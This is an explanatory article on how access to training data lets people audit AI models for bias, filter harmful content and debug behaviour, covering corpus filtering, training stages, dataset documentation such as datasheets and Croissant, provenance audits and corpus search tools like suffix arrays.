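# How knowledge of training data supports bias audits, content filtering and debugging of AI models

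## Training corpora and the ways of knowing what they contain

A training corpus is all the data an AI model learns from. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the corpus is mostly text, including web pages, academic papers, computer code and, later in training, sample conversations that show how an assistant should answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit this data well. Image generators learn in much the same way from captioned pictures.

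Knowing what a training corpus contains lets people do three things they can't do with only the finished model: compare a bias in the output with patterns in the text, remove harmful material before training, and look for the examples that caused a strange behavior. For example, anyone can notice that a chatbot that writes short stories calls every nurse "she", but finding out why, and what to change, takes some knowledge of the data. Developers differ widely in how much of that knowledge they share.

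### From the web to a corpus

Most large text corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives its data away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of the archive. The archive is an unrepresentative sample of the web. The crawler favours sites that many other sites link to, takes only some pages from each, and works from the United States, which skews the results toward English. Facebook and the New York Times block it. Common Crawl also deliberately leaves hate speech in the archive because researchers need it for their work on the subject.

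So developers filter their data in different ways. Google made C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", by applying simple rules to a 2019 crawl to keep well-formed text. The Pile, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, combines filtered web pages with biomedical papers, legal documents, code and public-domain books. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, assembled Dolma for its OLMo language models. LAION pairs captions with the web addresses of images, which users download themselves. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on it. Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* that selection, filtering and formatting all change a dataset, and that these changes carry over to the model.

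How much they alter it is clearest from Ai2's own account of its late-2025 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report how many web documents survived each step:

| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | The HTML code around the text | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filtering | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, garbled or repetitive text, anything not in English | 38.8 billion |
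| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | Near-identical copies | 9.8 billion |
| Substring deduplication | Long passages that recur across pages, such as menus and footers | 9.7 billion |

Someone had to decide what counts as too short, which addresses to block and which languages to keep. The Olmo team then made less mechanical decisions, sorting the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality. They rated quality with a classifier (a program that assigns labels) trained to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web pages. The good examples included chatbot conversations and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". "Quality" here therefore means resemblance to those examples, and a nurse's rambling memoir could easily score below a crisp explanation of blood pressure.

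The team then chose how much of each source to use, a step called mixing. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, scored each one on a set of tasks, and used the scores to predict the best proportions. The resulting mixture gave science and software a much larger share than they have on the web. Within each topic, the team dropped the worst pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The final corpus contained 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), of which 76% was web text, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code. The tasks measured knowledge, maths and programming, so any effect on how often nurses are women in the corpus was unintended.

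*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such accidents happen. It compared models trained on 25 different data recipes. Leaving out Reddit moved gender-stereotype scores closer to neutral on both tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two. Some of this may be chance, because the paper compared one training run per recipe. Among other models that differed only in their random starting point, scores for one type of bias varied by 19 percentage points.

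### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. If the text mostly refers to nurses as "she", "she" is usually the better guess, and training makes the model more likely to predict it. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens. About 58 billion of those tokens came from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. Some of this text came from templates, but much came from other models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote Reddit threads as multiple-choice questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages. This can make a bias harder to trace, because text from another company's model can carry that model's habits, and the company may have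 published nothing about where those habits came from.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with the responses it should give. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, the team assembled over two million examples, many of which repeat a prompt with a different response. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the reasoning and answers. Among other things, the team filtered out responses that mentioned other AI developers and reasoning that excessively reflected Chinese political values.

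The next stage uses preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the model more likely to produce the better one relative to the worse. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the "better" response came from a large Qwen model and the "worse" one from a much smaller Qwen model, with no person choosing between them. If the large model wrote "she" for nurses more often than the small one did, this stage would train Olmo 3 to do so more often too, even though no one intended it.

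The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score maths answers by checking them and code by running it. For open-ended chat, Olmo 3's team used another language model to score responses from 0 to 1, while other developers use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences. RL makes it harder to know the training data, because the responses do not exist until training is under way. A published list of prompts leaves out both the responses and their scores.

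### Four levels of knowledge

An outsider may have a list of a training corpus's sources, aggregate statistics, a searchable index, or full access to the data along with checkpoints (copies of the model that the developer saved during training). The tools that Yacine Jernite surveyed in Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023) fit roughly into these levels of access.

People who have only a **list of sources** can use what others have found out about those sources. A reader who sees "Common Crawl" can expect the data to favour English and well-linked sites, and knows that the raw material contained hate speech and pornography, but not whether the developer's filters caught any of it. The list supports only guesses about the nurse example or any other specific behaviour.

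**Aggregate statistics** are counts over the whole corpus, such as its most common websites, its mix of topics or the share of pages that a classifier flags as toxic. Datasheets and similar dataset documents often include some. For the nurse example, the useful count is how often "nurse" and "she" occur together, compared with how often they would by chance. Hugging Face offers a tool that computes such associations in C4 for words the user picks. A fixed table is much less useful because its publisher chose what to count, and total numbers of "he" and "she" don't show how often either occurs with "nurse". Averages are also a poor way to find the source of an odd behaviour, because a few hundred peculiar SFT examples would barely change them in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

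A **searchable index** lets people read the passages themselves, which can show that a count was misleading. A count might link "nurse" with "she" in "The nurse told Maria she could go home", although "she" is probably Maria, the patient. An index also helps with questions about particular items, such as whether the corpus contains a certain extremist pamphlet or a phrase that the model keeps repeating for no obvious reason. The search tool for ROOTS, the corpus behind the multilingual model BLOOM, shows matching snippets with potentially sensitive details blacked out, so a developer can offer search without handing over the data. But users have to know what to look for, and finding a passage does not prove that it affected the model.

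**Full access with checkpoints** removes most of these limits. Researchers can run their own classifiers over every document, redo a filter with different settings, and compare checkpoints to see when a behaviour appears. Ai2 released its first OLMo models, described in *OLMo* (2024), with more than 500 checkpoints and with tools that show which data went into each training step. Researchers can also try an ablation, retraining the model without the suspect data to see whether the behaviour goes away. This gives the most direct evidence of a cause of all these methods, but it takes a lot of computing power. Pretraining and midtraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, so researchers mostly run ablations of pretraining data on small models.

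Very few models come with this fourth level of access, and a model can be called "open" without it. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are open-weight models: anyone can download the parameters, run the model privately and train it further, but the companies do not release the training data. A fully open model comes with the data as well. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists what was released for the second OLMo generation: the weights, all the training data, the code, the training logs and thousands of checkpoints. Marin and Apertus are other fully open families. Even full openness has limits, since Olmo 3's data includes text from closed models such as GPT-4.1, and that text cannot be traced back to the data those models were trained on.

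### Why the nurse is always "she"

Testers can measure gender bias in a chatbot's outputs by asking for a thousand stories each about nurses, doctors and carpenters, varying the wording, and counting the pronouns. The counts show how strong the bias is, whether it extends across jobs, and how far it departs from the real workforce. They cannot show whether the model exaggerates a bias in its training data, which is called bias amplification. A model that always picks the most likely next word will write "she" every time whether 80% of the nurses in its corpus are women or all of them are.

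It also cannot show where the habit came from. The pretraining text may contain far more female nurses than male ones. The SFT examples may include a batch of stories in which every nurse is a woman, perhaps because one model wrote them all. Or the scorer in RL may give the "she" version slightly higher scores, and thousands of updates may turn that small difference into a consistent habit. The finished chatbot would behave identically in all three cases.

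An investigator with the data and the checkpoints can tell these cases apart. If the pretraining text is to blame, the base model already writes "she", and the counts in the corpus should be lopsided. If the SFT examples are to blame, the base model varies its pronouns, the next checkpoint does not, and the investigator can read the stories that caused the habit. If the reward is to blame, the habit appears only after RL, and an investigator who has the scorer can swap the pronouns in a story and see whether the score changes. Some open-weight releases include the base model with the assistant, which at least lets an investigator separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. The cause also determines the repair, and rewriting a batch of SFT stories takes far less work than repeating pretraining.

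Access to training data does not always explain a model's behaviour. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model write 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, including nurse, without stating anyone's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.3 times as high after SFT, 2.8 times after DPO and 3.1 times after RL. Because Olmo 3 is fully open, they could check whether the SFT data explained the first increase, and it did not seem to. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and mentions of most of the 15 occupations leaned male. The base model needed a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of the first increase, and the margins of error for the three later stages overlap so much that the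 rises after SFT could be noise. Still, someone with only the final checkpoint could not have known that the odds had changed during post-training.

Across more than 780 checkpoints, Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes form early in pretraining, in step with which words occur together in the corpus, and that post-training changes them little. They measured whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence or a non-stereotyped one, while Gadhia and colleagues counted the women in stories. Gadhia and colleagues also found that the base model's ranking of occupations remained after post-training, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women. The two studies seem to conflict, but could both be right if pretraining makes the model more likely to portray nurses as women than carpenters, and post-training then raises the share of women in nearly every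 job.

That leaves the reward signal, which is generally worth suspecting. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models favour stereotypical continuations of a text for gender and profession, but anti-stereotypical ones for race and religion. These tendencies can cancel out in an overall bias score, so a developer who checked only the average could approve a reward model that was training the chatbot to use "she" stereotypically.

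## Datasheets, data cards and provenance records

A reward model usually learns from a list of choices that people made between two responses. The list doesn't show who those people were, what instructions they had or how much they were paid. The dataset's makers know these facts, and since 2018 researchers have proposed several kinds of document for recording them.

### Datasheets and data statements

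Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took their idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their version for datasets is a set of about fifty questions in seven groups, which guard against different mistakes:

| Part | Typical question | What can go wrong without an answer |
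|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who paid for the dataset, and why? | A funder's interests shape the data and nobody notices |
| Composition | Which groups of people does it cover, and in what proportions? | A developer trains on data that leaves out many of the people the system will serve |
| Collection | Did the people in it know and consent? | A developer uses private data that its owners never agreed to share |
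| Cleaning and labelling | What did the makers change, and did they keep the original? | A developer studies word order in text that the makers had reduced to word counts |
| Uses | What should nobody use it for? | Data that suits one purpose leads to unfair treatment in another |
| Distribution | Which licence applies? | A company breaks the licence without knowing it |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how do users hear about it? | People go on training with a faulty old version |

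In one of their examples, three commercial programs that guessed gender from a photo of a face were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong up to 33% of the time for darker-skinned women. A count of the training faces by sex and skin tone could have warned a buyer.

Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the datasheet questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating datasheets because much of the value lies in making people think. When they tested the questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections.

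Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed a similar document for language data. It covers why the makers chose these texts, which variety of a language they contain, who wrote or spoke them, who labelled them, and the setting and intended audience. If the dataset builds on older ones, their statements go in an appendix. Some of this sounds too obvious to need a form, but earlier surveys of two conferences had found that between 33% and 81% of papers didn't even name the language they studied. (It always seemed to be English.)

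Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for an existing set of about 19,000 tweets labeled for hate speech. According to the statement, about 23% of the tweets were reactions to *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest. Some of the labels came from 16 experts chosen for their knowledge of feminism, only one of whom was a native English speaker. The dataset's makers had reasons for these choices, and the choices don't make the dataset bad, but a company that trained a general hate-speech filter on it would probably want to know how many of the tweets were about one cooking show.

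A data statement mainly guards against what Bender and Friedman call emergent bias, which appears when a system built for one population is used on another. In their hypothetical example, a hospital in the American Midwest gives a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, a program that detects disease outbreaks from tweets. The program fails there because the component that picks out English tweets was trained on carefully edited American and British text and discards most of the Nigerian ones. A data statement for that component would have let the Abuja hospital see the problem before installing the program.

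### A datasheet for toxic comments

Suppose a newspaper group builds a dataset for training a classifier to recognise toxic comments, and fills in a short datasheet. (This example is invented too.)

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you make it? | To moderate the comments on our American news sites |
| What does it contain? | 50,000 English comments from 2022–2024: 90% from American news sites, 10% from Glasgow football forums we bought in 2023 |
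| How did you collect them? | We copied public comments and did not notify the commenters |
| How did you label them? | Three people read each comment without the surrounding thread, and the majority decided |
| Who were the annotators? | 30 contractors in Ohio, all native speakers of American English |
| What should nobody use it for? | Nothing we know of |
| Who maintains it? | The moderation team, which corrects errors once a year |

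A year later a chatbot developer wants to train a classifier on these labels to remove toxic pages from a pretraining corpus. In Glasgow, "away and boil your head" is a mild, often friendly dismissal, but all three annotators in Ohio took it for a threat. Because they all made the same mistake, a check on how often annotators disagree would not reveal it. The classifier would learn to treat Glaswegian as toxic, the filter would delete a lot of harmless Scottish conversation, and the chatbot would be worse at understanding Scots.

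The newspaper group's answer about unsuitable uses shows that it never noticed the problem. But a developer who reads the sheet can see that the comments are Scottish and the annotators American, and can pay a few people from Glasgow to relabel a sample before training. The row about annotators comes from Bender and Friedman's form. The original datasheet has a question about who did the work and how much they earned, but none about their dialect. Gebru and colleagues mention annotators' native language as a possible addition for language datasets.

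### Data cards and Croissant

Long forms take time, so companies and websites have made shorter ones. Google released a brief "data card" with its Open Images dataset, and *Data Cards* (2022) turned the idea into a set of templates, arguing that they record facts about a dataset that nobody can discover by inspecting it. Hugging Face, one of the largest sites for sharing models and datasets, offers its own dataset card, with sections for a description of the data, its structure, how it was created, considerations for using it, and other information such as licensing.

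All of these are written for people, and a developer who combines hundreds of datasets won't read hundreds of cards. Croissant is a format for the same kind of information that software can read. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the format's four layers with PASS, a large collection of images. The metadata layer holds the dataset's name, description, licence and citation. The resource layer lists the files, which for PASS include an archive of pictures and a table of facts about them. The structure layer shows how the files fit together, so a program can match each picture to its row in the table. The semantic layer records what the values mean, for instance that two columns are a latitude and a longitude, or that some examples are for testing only. A "responsible AI" extension adds fields for the subjects that datasheets cover, such as how people labelled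 the data.

By 2024, Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML described more than 400,000 datasets in the Croissant format, but these descriptions can be incomplete. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a website can work out a dataset's structure from its files, but the context has to come from what people have written. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that all 554,300 Hugging Face datasets it covers had a creation date and a download count, which the site records automatically, but only 12.9% listed a task and 10.2% a language. A program could use a Croissant file with these gaps to load the data without anyone knowing what language it was in.

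### Documentation debt

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) use the term "documentation debt" for what developers incur when they build datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They argue that without documentation, people cannot study the data to reduce the harm it does, and those harmed by the model have no recourse. They recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as that budget allows developers to document.

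Outsiders can sometimes supply part of a dataset's missing documentation. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) is a retrospective datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train several early language models. But Bender and Friedman, who also wrote their own examples retrospectively, warn that memories fade and that the original makers may be unreachable.

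How much data the remedy would allow depends on what counts as thorough documentation. If a person must look at every document, the 9.7 billion web pages left after Olmo 3's filtering would take one person about 80,000 years of full-time work at a minute each, and nobody could train a modern language model. If developers must record each source, each filter and how much each filter removed, the remedy is demanding but possible, and Ai2 has largely done this for Olmo 3. The weaker standard seems more useful for judging developers, though it leaves many pages that no one has read.

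### Following datasets through repackaging

Documentation also gets lost as datasets are reused and combined. One team collects questions from a website, a second cleans them, and a third bundles them with two hundred other datasets. People who train on the bundle may cite only the bundle itself. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and AI researchers, traced the origins of 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, which contained 1,858 datasets.

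In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded where each text first came from, who made it into a dataset and which collection repackaged it. Volunteers went through about 500 papers to find the original sources, but the makers of 7% of the datasets had never identified the web pages they drew on. To find the right licence for a dataset, the auditors gathered every licence that anyone had listed for it, looked for those that its makers had given to the data itself, and classed the dataset by the strictest.

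The auditors checked GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, which listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The audit reduced that share to 30%. Where the sites did list a licence, it was often wrong, commonly because someone had applied the licence for a project's code to its data. Mahari and colleagues report that Hugging Face was too permissive in 27% of cases. That figure includes 217 datasets for which the site listed no licence and the auditors found a ban on commercial use. The more blatant errors are the 122 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use despite such a ban. The auditors also counted OpenAI's terms of use as a ban on commercial use. Those terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models, and whether they bind third parties is disputed.

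A licence doesn't affect how a model behaves, but it is short and has legal force, and companies employ people to look for it. If even licences go missing this often, a note about the annotators' dialect probably has little chance of being kept.

The audit also measured how well the datasets cover each country's languages. For each language, Mahari and colleagues multiplied the share of a country's people who speak it by the number of datasets that include it, then added up the results. English-speaking and western European countries scored highest, while much of Asia, Africa and South America had little coverage. The method overstates coverage for countries where English is a common second language. If a fifth of a country's people speak English and 1,000 datasets contain English, English adds 200 points to the country's score, even if all the text was written in the United States. Mahari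 and colleagues found that where countries of the Global South appeared to have coverage, the text almost always came from North American or European creators and websites.

### How completely makers fill in the forms

Most datasets come with very little documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that only 30.9% of the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 had a card with any content. Widely used datasets were better documented, and that 30.9% accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most popular datasets with cards, 86% had filled in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. But even in the top 100, the section on biases, limitations and social impact made up only 2.1% of the text.

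For *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first released in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four sites. 95% of the pages described tasks the data had already been used for, but only 39% explained how the makers had sampled, cleaned or labelled it, 19% gave the dates of collection and 2% warned against particular uses. On Hugging Face, 44% of the pages had some information about the people who did the cleaning and labelling, while none did on the other three sites. Rondina and colleagues attribute differences like this largely to the sites' own forms, because makers tend to fill in the boxes they are given.

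Research papers document datasets more fully than download pages do. Arda and colleagues looked for 30 Croissant fields in 602 papers about datasets, most of them popular ones, and found 64% of the fields on average. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than 25% said when the data was collected. The average is approximate because a language model filled in the fields for 500 of the papers with no human check. In the 102 papers that people did check, the average was 72%.

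Conference rules may improve dataset documentation. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has a track for dataset papers that encourages authors to attach documentation. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 of its papers with papers in scientific data journals. It found that 65% of the NeurIPS papers discussed how far the data would generalise, compared with 8% in the journals, and 58% raised social concerns, compared with 12%. The track's encouragement can't explain the whole gap, since people who publish at an AI conference expect others to train models on their data. In 2026 NeurIPS made Croissant's responsible-AI fields compulsory for dataset papers. A company that trains a chatbot does not have to publish there, although EU law requires it to release a summary of its training data.

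Documentation of finished models is less complete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) generated "bills of materials", which are machine-readable lists of a system's components, for models on Hugging Face. Only 39% contained any information about datasets. Such gaps can also prevent a bias audit. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found that 30% of competition tasks gave the numbers of men and women among the patients, and 5% gave a detailed breakdown by age. If a model trained on a dataset without the numbers of men and women misses more tumours in women, an outsider can't easily tell whether the training data included too few women.

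### What the maker doesn't know

A datasheet can be complete and still be useless. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue that authors give vague answers, reviewers lack the time to check them, and people who use datasets seldom read the datasheets. They propose that reviewers or language models score each dataset against fixed criteria. Scoring might catch vague answers, but a confident and specific answer can also be wrong, and Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Dataset makers also have a reason to withhold information, because an honest answer can expose them to lawsuits.

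The harder objection is that makers can only report what they know. If the newspaper group had forgotten that it once bought some Glasgow football forums, its datasheet would have described the comments simply as English, and the developer would have had no reason to worry. Extracting the answers automatically, as Arda and colleagues do, doesn't help, because the software can only find what somebody wrote down.

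The usual reply is to pair the datasheet with measurements of the data itself. The developer could run a program that recognises dialects and find that a tenth of the comments are in Scottish dialect, and that annotators marked these as toxic three times as often as the rest. The annotators may have misread the dialect, or the Scottish comments may really be ruder because more of them come from football forums than from local news sites. The developer would have reason to check for misreading first, because the datasheet records that the annotators were thirty contractors in Ohio.

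## Searching a corpus and measuring what is in it

A dialect recogniser could process the newspaper group's 50,000 comments in a few minutes. Pretraining corpora contain billions of documents, so even a simple question, such as how many are copies, takes some planning to answer. To count something, a program has to run over the whole corpus and add up the results. Searching relies on an index, which has to be built first but then gives the location of a word or phrase almost at once.

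In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) built tools to search corpora and measure their contents, and ran sixteen analyses on ten English corpora. These included C4, the Pile, the open corpus RedPajama, and the captions of LAION-2B-en, the English part of a very large LAION image collection.

### Counting

The most common websites are easy to find, because each processor can tally its share of the documents and a program can add up the tallies. Duplicates are harder, because recognising a copy requires keeping every earlier document in memory, which for C4 would take over 800 gigabytes. Elazar and colleagues therefore used a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, and different texts almost never do, so the program only has to store the codes.

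About half the documents in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en were duplicates. In the Pile, more than 60% were, but its makers had repeated some sources on purpose. Duplicates matter partly because a model is more likely to memorise a text that occurs many times.

Matching documents by fingerprint misses near-copies, because changing a single comma changes the whole fingerprint. C4 had no exact duplicates, but a suspicious number of its documents had exactly the same length. Many came from templates, including one that a phone-lookup website reused across pages, changing only the number. In the Pile, nearly 1% of documents were exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone had truncated documents in a collection of maths problems at that length. Counts like these are easy to compute and can expose mistakes that nobody thought to look for. Dolma's developers used them while building the dataset and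 found bugs in their code for removing duplicates.

To count personal data, Elazar and colleagues searched for strings of characters formatted like email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They estimated that the largest corpus, mC4-en, contained about 200 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. They also checked 100 matches of each kind by hand in each corpus. In C4, 99 of the 100 email addresses were real, but in the LAION captions only 7 of the 100 phone numbers were. This method also misses private information that has no fixed format, such as "Maria from the bakery has started chemotherapy", which most people would consider more private than an email address.

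### Finding a phrase with a suffix array

Running through the whole corpus again for every new question is slow, so search tools do most of the work in advance. The usual index is like the one at the back of a book, with a list of documents for each word. A suffix array works better for long phrases. Suppose the whole corpus is this sentence:

> the nurse called the doctor and the nurse waited

A suffix is everything from a given word to the end, so this corpus has nine suffixes, one for each word. The suffix array is the list of their starting positions, in alphabetical order of the suffixes:

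| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the nurse waited |
| 2 | 3 | called the doctor and the nurse waited |
| 3 | 5 | doctor and the nurse waited |
| 4 | 2 | nurse called the doctor and the nurse waited |
| 5 | 8 | nurse waited |
| 6 | 4 | the doctor and the nurse waited |
| 7 | 1 | the nurse called the doctor and the nurse waited |
| 8 | 7 | the nurse waited |
| 9 | 9 | waited |

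Every phrase in the corpus is the beginning of at least one suffix, and suffixes that begin the same way are next to each other. To find "the nurse", a program starts at the middle row, "nurse waited". "The nurse" comes later in the alphabet, so the program ignores rows 1 to 5 and goes to the middle of the remaining rows. After a few steps like this, it finds the first matching row, 7, and the last, 8. The phrase occurs 8 − 7 + 1 = 2 times, at words 1 and 7. It is followed once by "called" and once by "waited".

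The computer stores only the text and the column of starting positions, because it can look up each suffix in the text when needed. Each step of the search halves the number of rows left, so finding either end of the matching rows takes about 40 steps in a corpus of a trillion words.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built the *Infini-gram* index, which uses suffix arrays to search Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4, a total of five trillion tokens. Indexing RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens took one machine about two days. Once the index was built, counting a phrase of any length took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The tool can also find documents that contain several phrases, such as "nurse" and "she". OLMoTrace, which matches a model's output to its training data, builds on it. The main drawback is disk space, as the index takes up 3.5 times as much as the tokens alone. *Infini-gram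 mini* (2025) describes a compressed version that needs only 0.44 times the size of the original text, but retrieving one 3,000-character document can take several seconds, and searching for two phrases together is too slow to be practical.

Both tools find only exact matches, so a search for "the nurse said she" will not find "according to the nurse, who was just finishing her shift". *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool for trillion-token corpora that also matches passages with similar words substituted, or with words added or missing. This helps with light rewording, but the tool would probably still miss a passage that makes the same point in a completely different sentence.

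A search for benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in the training corpus, can miss questions that someone has posted in other words or in translation. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for 82 test sets and counted a question as present if all its parts occurred in the same document. They did not find 67 of the 82 test sets, though reworded or translated versions may still be in the corpora. RedPajama contained every question in COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect, so a good COPA score from a model trained on RedPajama would be very weak evidence that the model can reason about cause and effect.

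### Searching BLOOM's corpus

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a search page for ROOTS, BLOOM's 1.6-terabyte training corpus, which covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Putting a query in quotation marks runs an exact search using a suffix array. Without quotation marks, the tool runs a "fuzzy" search, which splits documents into snippets of up to 128 words and ranks them by how well their words match the query, in any order.

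All 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth in the corpus concern Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, so they are not evidence that BLOOM had information about the death of Elizabeth II in 2022.

The tool also helped investigate a known bias. Earlier research had found that GPT-3 tended to continue "Two Muslims walked into" with violence, and 4 of 10 continuations from BLOOM mentioned guns or death. An exact search for the phrase mostly returned academic papers about this bias. When the search was just "Two Muslims", many passages from OSCAR, a web-crawled part of the corpus, mentioned violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia and academic papers were more varied. OSCAR may therefore have caused the bias, but proving this would take an experiment.

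A text can also be in the corpus without the model having learned it. BLOOM could recite Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which Piktus and colleagues found in at least 47 places in the corpus, but it could not complete a less famous line from *Macbeth*, which appeared in at least 7. However, if a thorough search for a harmful passage finds nothing, the model is less likely to have learned it.

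The exact search distinguishes capital letters and punctuation, so "Nurse" and "nurse" give different results. The fuzzy search works better in some languages than in others. For English, French, Arabic and several others, it uses software that applies some of the language's grammar and can match different forms of a word. For Vietnamese, Basque and the Indian and African languages, it only splits the text at spaces. In Basque, "house" is *etxe* and "in the house" is *etxean*, so a search for one would miss the other. Someone who searched for the same slur in English and Basque could easily undercount it in Basque and conclude that the Basque text was cleaner.

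Piktus and colleagues found Danish and Ukrainian text in the corpus, although neither language was listed or supposed to be there.

### What was in C4

Auditors can learn a lot about a corpus from its web addresses alone. Google published the scripts for making the C4 corpus but not the corpus itself, and running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues put a copy online and examined its 365 million documents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

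The website that contributed the most text to the English corpus was Google Patents. News sites and Wikipedia were also near the top, and about 34 million tokens came from US military sites. More than 10% of the patents came from countries whose patent offices require another language, such as Japanese. Google translates these patents into English by machine, which can introduce errors. For some older patents, software had first converted a scan of the paper original to text, misspelling some words and dropping others.

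Dodge and colleagues treat the 10% as an upper limit, because some offices also accept translations from the applicant. They found this text because they knew how Google Patents works. They would have missed machine-written text on an ordinary website, and there is surely much more of it now than in April 2019, when Common Crawl collected the pages in C4.

Just over half of a sample of the pages were hosted in the United States. Nigeria has tens of millions of English speakers, but only about 3 pages were hosted there for every 10,000 hosted in the United States. Some of this gap must come from Nigerian websites that rent servers abroad, though there would have to be a great many of them to explain all of it. A developer who wanted the model to understand Nigerian English would have good reason to look for more data.

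A contamination rate needs explanation because its effect depends on which part of a test is in the corpus. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for test data, ignoring capitals and punctuation and counting only whole matches. For XSum, a test in which models summarise news articles, 15% of the correct summaries were in C4, so a model could have scored points by remembering them. For QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, C4 contained 54% of the sentences but only 2% of the questions. The 54% probably matters less than XSum's 15%, because a model that has read one of these sentences, which come from Wikipedia, still has to work out whether it answers the question.

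An audit of the finished corpus can't show what the filters removed. Dodge and colleagues therefore rebuilt C4 without its banned-word filter and found that the filter had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. They warn that their methods may work less well in other languages, because common tools such as language detectors work best on English.

### Estimating how much of a corpus is harmful

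Researchers cannot count toxic documents with an exact search, because toxic text has no fixed wording. They use classifiers instead. The classifier that Elazar and colleagues used flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus. Because classifiers make mistakes, the true share could be higher or lower.

Anyone who knows how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake can correct for them. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful documents that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless documents that it leaves alone. The flagged documents are a mixture of real finds and false alarms:

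flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists also use for medical tests:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and flags 1.5% of a corpus. The true rate is then (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.89, or about 0.56%. For a million documents, the numbers look like this:

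| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,056 | 9,944 | 15,000 |
| Not flagged | 562 | 984,438 | 985,000 |
| Total | 5,618 | 994,382 | 1,000,000 |

Only about a third of the flagged documents are harmful, even though the classifier is right about 99% of the time, because there are so many harmless documents that 1% of them outnumber all the harmful ones. A developer who deleted everything flagged would remove mostly harmless documents and still leave 562 harmful ones in the corpus.

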